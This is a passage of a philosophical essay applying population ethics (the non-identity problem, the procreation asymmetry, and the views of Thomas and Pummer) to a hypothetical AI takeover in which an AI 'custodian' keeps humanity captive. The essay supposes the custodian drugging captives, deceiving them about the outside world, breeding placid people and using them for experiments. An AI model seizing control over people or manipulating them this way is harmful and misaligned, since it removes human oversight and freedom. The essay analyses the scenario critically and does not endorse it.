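Most of these accounts explain what someone can complain about and do not rank outcomes. They all let us condemn an AI that kills everyone, because the people it kills have rights and can suffer harm. They are harder to apply if the AI spares existing people and decides only whether to allow births. A person who never exists has no master, no violated rights and no life below a threshold. As far as the descendants are concerned, these accounts can count against allowing births but not in favour of it, much like the complaints that Horton says backfire. Sparrow grants that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, but does not say which.

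Harman gives the clearest answer. She thinks the benefits a person would enjoy are a reason to create that person, but a weaker kind of reason than our reasons against harming people. She imagines that people several generations from now will begin to suffer the sort of harm that radioactive waste causes unless we let humanity die out. She thinks it would still be permissible to have children, because extinction would be a grave enough loss to justify the harm, even if we considered only what it would mean for us and for the last generation.

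On Harman's view, then, captives may have children who will also be captives if humanity would otherwise end, unless the harm to the children is too severe for preventing that end to justify. Once freedom is no longer possible, a custodian could offer the same justification for allowing the births, but not for the takeover.

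## What follows if the descendants' lives are poor?

An AI custodian that cares only a little about people, or keeps them for experiments, could give them miserable lives. The argument that a takeover harms no descendant assumes their lives are worth living, so it fails for anyone whose life is not. Miserable lives also complicate the comparison with extinction, because many people think misery is a reason not to create a life but happiness is not a reason to create one.

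### Three grades of life

Suppose we could score the good and bad things in a life separately, and find the person's welfare by subtracting one from the other.

| Life | Good | Bad | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free future | 85 | 5 | 80 |
| Restricted custody | 35 | 5 | 30 |
| Painful custody | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Custody not worth living | 20 | 40 | −20 |

A woman in restricted custody is safe and healthy but can do very little. A woman in painful custody has close friends and absorbing work, but the custodian's experiments leave her in pain for years. Both have a welfare of 30, so the non-identity argument applies equally to them.

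The non-identity argument fails against the complaint of a woman whose welfare is −20. Her life is bad for her, whether or not we can compare existing with never existing, and few philosophers besides Heyd would deny that this counts against causing it. Her complaint is about having been born at all, so it doesn't depend on a comparison with the free future. She could make the same complaint against a custodian that allowed her birth when the only alternative was extinction.

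The non-identity argument applies to one person at a time. If nine descendants have lives worth living and a tenth does not, the argument may show that the takeover did not harm the nine, but it doesn't cover the tenth. The AI could still claim that the happiness of the nine justifies her misery, but that is a different and much more disputed defence.

### The procreation asymmetry

The *procreation asymmetry* is the claim that we need not create happy people for their sake but must not create miserable ones. One common explanation is that a miserable child can object to having been created, but if we don't create a happy child, nobody exists to be deprived of that life.

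Critics including Peter Singer and MacAskill find it inconsistent to treat a child's future misery as a reason not to conceive her without treating her future happiness as a reason to conceive her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Roberts's reply. She grants that both children lose something, but counts a loss only if the person who suffers it exists in the future where it occurs. The miserable child's loss therefore counts, but not the loss to a happy child who is never conceived.

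Roberts's rule is consistent and applies to possible and actual people alike. But like narrow views that restrict harm in this way, it doesn't explain why the happy child's loss should count for nothing.

If the asymmetry is right, and good lives count for nothing at all, miserable descendants can make custody worse than extinction, but no number of contented ones can make it better than extinction.

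### Twenty generations under custody

Suppose custody lasts for twenty generations of ten people. In each generation, nine people have lives worth 30 and one has a life worth −20. The 180 good lives add up to 5,400 and the 20 bad ones to −400. The ten existing people gain 300 in total by escaping extinction.

If bad lives count and good ones don't, twenty generations of custody come out 100 worse than extinction, since 300 minus 400 is −100. Each generation subtracts 20, so custody would be better than extinction if it lasted fourteen generations, equal to it at fifteen, and worse if it lasted any longer. On the total view, each generation instead adds 250, and twenty generations of custody are 5,300 better than extinction.

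These sums count only welfare. In this example, the AI would cause extinction by killing ten people who have a right to live, so a result of −100 would not show that killing them is permissible.

Ignoring good lives altogether also counts against the free future, which would contain some miserable people too. Suppose each free generation would have a million people, one in a thousand of them at −20, while each captive generation would have only a thousand, one in ten of them at −20. Each free generation would then contain 20,000 points of misery and each captive generation only 2,000. As far as later people are concerned, custody would be better than freedom, and an empty Earth would be better than either. Hardly anyone who accepts the asymmetry wants to accept this conclusion.

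### Can good lives make up for bad ones?

The philosopher Nils Holtug argued in 2004 that the asymmetry does lead to a conclusion of this kind. He imagined people who would be equally happy whether they continued the human race or let it end by having no children. Among billions of future people, a few would surely be miserable. Under the asymmetry, their misery would count but the happiness of the rest would not, so it would be better to have no children.

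Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, replies that Holtug assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must add up to something bad. Mogensen asks us to compare three outcomes, which all contain one person with a welfare of 5:

- Nobody else exists.
- Two more people exist, with a welfare of 1 each.
- The same two people exist, one at −1 and the other at 5.

The second outcome is not worse than the first, since it only adds people with good lives. The third seems better than the second, because one person loses 2 and the other gains 4. So the third is not worse than the first, even though it adds a miserable person and a happy one. The happy life is neutral, yet it can offset the badness of the miserable life. John Broome, who first noticed this possibility, called such neutrality "greedy" and took it as a reason to reject the idea that adding good lives is neutral. Mogensen thinks defenders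 of the asymmetry can accept greedy neutrality.

The weakest step is the claim that the third outcome is better than the second, because the third pushes one person below zero to benefit another. That seems tolerable when the person falls from 1 to −1, but it would be much less plausible if they fell from 1 to a lifetime of torture. *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* objects that MacAskill defends creating happy people without asking whether any amount of good can outweigh extreme suffering. Someone who thinks it cannot might accept Mogensen's argument when the descendant's life is at −20 but reject it when the custodian tortures the descendant.

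Thomas, in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (2019), works out how much the good lives in a population might offset. On all his versions of the asymmetry, good lives can cancel reasons against creating a population but cannot supply a reason for creating it. On a *hard* version, they can cancel only the misery of other new people, while on a *soft* version they can also cancel losses to people who would exist anyway. The table applies his formulas to the twenty generations.

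| How good lives count | Custody compared with extinction | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 300 − 400 = −100 | Extinction |
| Soft asymmetry | 300 − 400 = −100, which good lives raise to 0 | Neither |
| Hard asymmetry | 300 + 0, as good lives cancel the −400 | Custody |
| In full, as on the total view | 300 − 400 + 5,400 = 5,300 | Custody |

The soft version first subtracts the descendants' misery from the existing people's gain, which leaves −100. The good lives then cancel this deficit but can't create a surplus. The hard version keeps the existing people's gain separate, so all 300 points remain. These are Thomas's formulas for narrow views. His wide versions depend on the average welfare of any extra people. Since the descendants average 25, the soft and hard wide versions both favour custody by 300.

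The hard version is stricter when births make existing people worse off. Suppose existing people live under custody at 50, but food is so limited that raising one generation of ten would bring them down to 45. Under the hard version, they are not permitted to have the children, because the children's good lives cannot make up for the 50 points that existing people would lose in total. The soft version permits them to. Thomas doesn't choose between the two, but he finds it puzzling that a happy life could justify somebody else's misery and yet not justify a slight loss to a person who is doing well.

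He also applies the asymmetry to a society that expects a great future but faces small and equal chances of extinction and of a "drab" future, which has as many people as the great one but in which lives are barely worth living on average. The society could remove either risk with the same sacrifice by people alive now. Under all four of his versions of the asymmetry, doing nothing is wrong and removing the risk of the drab future is permissible. Under the two hard versions, removing that risk is required. This result assumes, among other things, that the expected misery in the drab future exceeds the sacrifice by present people. AI custody of a large population living wretched lives would be much like a drab future, so someone who sees no value in adding happy generations could still have a strong reason, for the sake of later people, to make sacrifices to prevent a takeover that led to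 it.

### Pummer's two kinds of reason

Thomas's formulas use each person's overall welfare, so they treat the women in restricted custody and the women in painful custody alike. Pummer counts the suffering within a life separately from the happiness, even when the life as a whole is worth living.

Pummer begins with rescues. If you can save a stranger from a falling boulder by pressing a button, you must. If you can save the stranger only by losing your legs, you still have a reason to do it, but you may refuse. Pummer calls the stranger's need a *requiring reason*, which tends to make an act obligatory. The threat to your legs is a *permitting reason*, which can make it acceptable to refuse without making it wrong to help.

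Pummer then imagines a button that would create Amy, who would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering. She could object to being created because of her suffering, although she has no complaint about her life overall, so the suffering gives us a requiring reason not to create her. Her happiness gives us no requiring reason to create her, since she could not complain if she never existed. But it gives us a permitting reason, and Pummer thinks sixty years of happiness is enough to make creating her permissible. Without permitting reasons, any suffering in a child's life would make it wrong to have her.

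Suppose we could instead create Bobby, who would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering. Pummer's solution to the non-identity problem depends on treating permitting reasons as comparative. Amy's happiness gives us a permitting reason to create her rather than nobody, but not to create her rather than Bobby, because she would be no happier than he would. Her suffering is then an unopposed reason against creating her, so creating her is wrong. Pummer leaves open whether it also *wrongs* her.

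If Amy and Bobby would each suffer for six months, but Amy would have forty years of happiness and Bobby sixty, their suffering gives equally strong reasons against creating each of them. Pummer adds that happiness can *silence* a reason, meaning weaken or remove it. Bobby's extra twenty years silence much of the reason against creating him. Amy has no extra happiness to silence the reason against creating her, so on this view it is wrong to create her here too.

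He supports this addition with a case in which pressing a button both creates Amy and saves an existing man, Fred, from a broken toe. It seems you ought to press it. But Amy's six months of suffering counts for more than a broken toe, so you would be free to let Fred break his toe unless her happiness silences the reason against creating her.

### What Pummer's view implies about custody

Painful custody is the easiest case for Pummer's view. Each captive has 40 points of suffering, compared with 5 for each person in the free future, and also has less happiness. The captives' suffering is a requiring reason against the takeover, and their happiness gives no permitting reason to create them instead of free people. The takeover is therefore wrong on account of the descendants, even though each of them has a life worth living.

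Restricted custody resembles the case in which Amy and Bobby suffer equally. Captives and free people each have 5 points of suffering, but free people have 50 more points of happiness. That happiness removes much of the reason against creating them, so the takeover is again wrong.

Suppose, however, that the custodian removes the last 5 points of suffering from restricted custody, along with 5 points of happiness. Each captive still has a welfare of 30, but now has nothing in her life to complain about. On Pummer's view, there is then no requiring reason to prefer the free future for later people's sake. The objection based on the gap between 30 and 80 therefore disappears, even though the gap is unchanged.

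Pummer accepts this kind of result and thinks we resist it because we fail to imagine the case properly. He describes an Amy who appears as an adult on a distant, empty planet. She enjoys food, scenery and mathematics, is never even mildly bored, and is perfectly content with a fairly short life. He suggests that if we really picture her, we will no longer think it wrong to create her instead of someone happier. He also doubts that falling below some standard of adequate happiness gives a person a complaint. If it did, it could be wrong to open your fridge if doing so would create a creature that lived one pleasant day and died peacefully watching the sunset.

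The example of the empty planet is persuasive, but nobody put Amy there to keep her from anything. When we imagine contented captives, we may be objecting to the custodian's power over them. To test the welfare claim alone, we should imagine people who can't cross the mountains around their pleasant valley. It is much less obvious that anything is wrong with their lives, though many people would still think it better to bring about the lives at 80.

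A more serious objection is that the reason against the takeover in restricted custody comes from the captives' 5 points of suffering, so it can be no stronger than that suffering warrants. It would be hardly any stronger if the people in the free future would have had lives at 800 instead of 80. Most people who object to confining the descendants think it matters how much better the free lives would have been, and not only because the good in those lives would cancel the suffering in them.

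The view also doesn't settle whether the custodian may create captives when the only alternative is to allow no births. The captives' happiness gives it a permitting reason, but Pummer doesn't say how much happiness is enough. Amy had 120 times as much happiness as suffering. The woman in restricted custody has seven times as much, and the woman in painful custody less than twice as much. It might therefore be wrong to create someone in painful custody even if the alternative is to create nobody. Pummer warns that the higher the proportion of happiness to suffering we require, the closer we come to condemning all procreation, and plenty of ordinary people suffer for more than six months in sixty years.

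Other people's happiness might permit the creation of the one descendant in ten who lives at −20. Pummer thinks it can permit creating one slightly miserable person alongside billions of very happy ones, and suspects it could even permit creating someone who suffers for sixty years. But he denies that any number of *barely* happy people could justify such a life. A person's own happiness also does more to justify her suffering than a stranger's does. Nine captives at 30 for every one at −20 fall between his examples, and his view doesn't settle whether creating the one is permissible.

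Pummer's view can also lead in a circle, much like the one Parfit found with Tom, Dick and Harry. If a custodian can raise any two of three embryos, one child in every pair may have 50 but could have had 100 in another pair. Pummer suggests three ways to avoid concluding that every choice is then wrong, but commits to none of them. An ordinary takeover would not raise this difficulty.

### Where the line falls

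The argument so far has assumed that we know how bad a life must be before it is not worth living. One familiar test, whether the person would choose to go on living, is unreliable. People go on living out of fear of death or for the sake of their families, and someone whose life has been terrible overall may still have a few good years ahead. The test would be even less reliable under custody, because the custodian could prevent suicide or breed people to cling to life.

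In surveys, people rate their lives from 0 to 10, but the ratings don't show which score marks a neutral life. The Happier Lives Institute, which researches wellbeing, points out that the neutral score may differ between measures. If welfare is happiness, the neutral score might be 5, for someone who is neither happy nor unhappy. If welfare is life satisfaction, it could be a different score. The institute notes that picking a number between 0 and 5 avoids the extremes but lacks a theoretical justification.

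A mistake about where zero lies could change the verdict even on the total view. Suppose zero is 27 points higher than we thought. Nine descendants in ten are then at 3 instead of 30, and one in ten is at −47 instead of −20. Over the twenty generations, the good lives add up to 540 and the bad ones to −940. Existing people still gain 300 by escaping extinction, because the correction lowers their scores under custody and under extinction equally. On the total view, custody is then 100 points worse than extinction, although 90% of the descendants still have lives worth living.

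### Engineered contentment

A custodian that wanted to avoid complaints might change what people feel or want instead of improving their circumstances. It could drug the captives, teach them that the outside world is horrible, or select embryos for placid temperaments over many generations. Whether this makes their lives go better depends on what welfare is.

According to *hedonism*, welfare consists of pleasant and unpleasant experience, so real contentment counts in full whatever produces it. If drugs made life in the bunker feel as good as life in the free future, the captives would have a welfare of 80, and hedonists would have nothing to object to in their lives. A woman who was merely sedated, and felt neither pain nor much pleasure, would have a welfare close to zero.

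According to *desire theories*, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. A custodian can meet this standard by reducing what people want until it matches what the bunker provides. But if each satisfied desire adds to welfare, a woman who wants only three things and gets them may be worse off than someone who gets ninety of the hundred things she wants. Some desire theorists count only desires that a person would keep if she knew all the facts, including how she came to have them. This excludes contentment that depends on lies about the outside world, but it may not exclude contentment that the custodian has bred into her, since she might learn exactly how she was bred and still want to stay.

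*Objective-list theories* say that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and perhaps freedom. A contented captive could lack several of these, which would make her life less good but wouldn't by itself make it bad. Her life could be bad overall only if the list also included things that are bad in themselves, such as being deceived or controlled by someone else.

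This matters for Pummer's view because he counts anything that is bad for a person as suffering, whether or not she feels it. If captivity is bad in itself for the woman who is happy in it, she has a complaint that the custodian can't remove by improving her mood. If captivity only deprives her of good things, the custodian can remove her complaint that way. The dispute over contented captives therefore depends partly on whether being unfree harms them or only denies them a benefit, and philosophers who accept objective-list theories of well-being disagree about this.

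The timing of the custodian's engineering also matters. If it drugs a grown woman who has been trying to escape, it overrides what she wants, and most desire theorists would count that against it. Choosing a placid embryo instead of a restless one overrides nobody's wishes, and the non-identity problem returns because the restless child would have been someone else.

### Would captives have reason to stop having children?

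Holtug imagined free people making this choice, but captives might actually face it, knowing that one child in ten will have a life at −20. Suppose that without children, each of the ten captives now alive would lose 10 points through loneliness and lack of help in old age, a total loss of 100. If they keep having children, each new generation of ten adds 20 points of misery, so after more than five generations the misery exceeds that loss. On a view that counts bad lives and ignores good ones, they should stop having children.

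On the soft asymmetry, the captives may choose whether to have children, because the good lives cancel out the misery. The hard asymmetry favours having children, for the sake of the captives already alive. But the loss from childlessness would be their own, and people may usually accept a loss to themselves, so this is a weak argument for telling unwilling captives to become parents. On the total view, the captives have a strong reason to keep having children, mostly because of the 5,400 points in the good lives.

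A single couple would have to weigh a nine in ten chance that their child has a life at 30 against a one in ten chance of a life at −20. The child's expected welfare is 25. Thomas argues against forbidding births merely because they carry some risk of misery. He imagines a child, Eve, whose welfare depends on a coin toss. She gets 100 if the coin lands heads or tails, and −1 if it lands on its edge, which is extremely unlikely. If only the chance of harm counted, it would be wrong to create her, and since any child might turn out to be miserable, it would be wrong to have any child.

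Thomas extends the argument to groups. Suppose ten captive couples each have a child, knowing that exactly one of the children will be miserable but not which one. Each child's prospects are the same as before, with an expected welfare of 25. If one couple may take the risk, it is hard to see why ten may not, even though one child is now certain to be miserable. He sets aside the possibility that parents should be especially cautious with a child's life. A one-in-ten chance of a life not worth living is far higher than the chance that a coin lands on its edge, and someone who thinks that risk too high for one couple should also think it too high for ten.

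If almost every child would have a life at −20, the captives have a strong reason to stop having children on all these views. The custodian would still be at fault for putting them in that position, just as the owner is chiefly to blame if an enslaved couple's child grows up in slavery. In restricted custody, where every child would have a life at 30, concern for the children gives the captives little or no reason to stop. Painful custody is the hardest case, because a birth there might be wrong on Pummer's view but good on the total view.

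Captives might also have reasons for or against having children that do not concern the children's welfare. If the custodian breeds people for experiments, refusing to have children would deprive it of subjects. But captives might want children because they hope a later generation will be released, or because they think the human species should continue, which Thomas allows could matter apart from anyone's welfare. Refusing might not prevent the births, because a custodian with stored embryos and artificial wombs could raise children without the captives. Those children would grow up under custody without parents, which could well make their lives worse.
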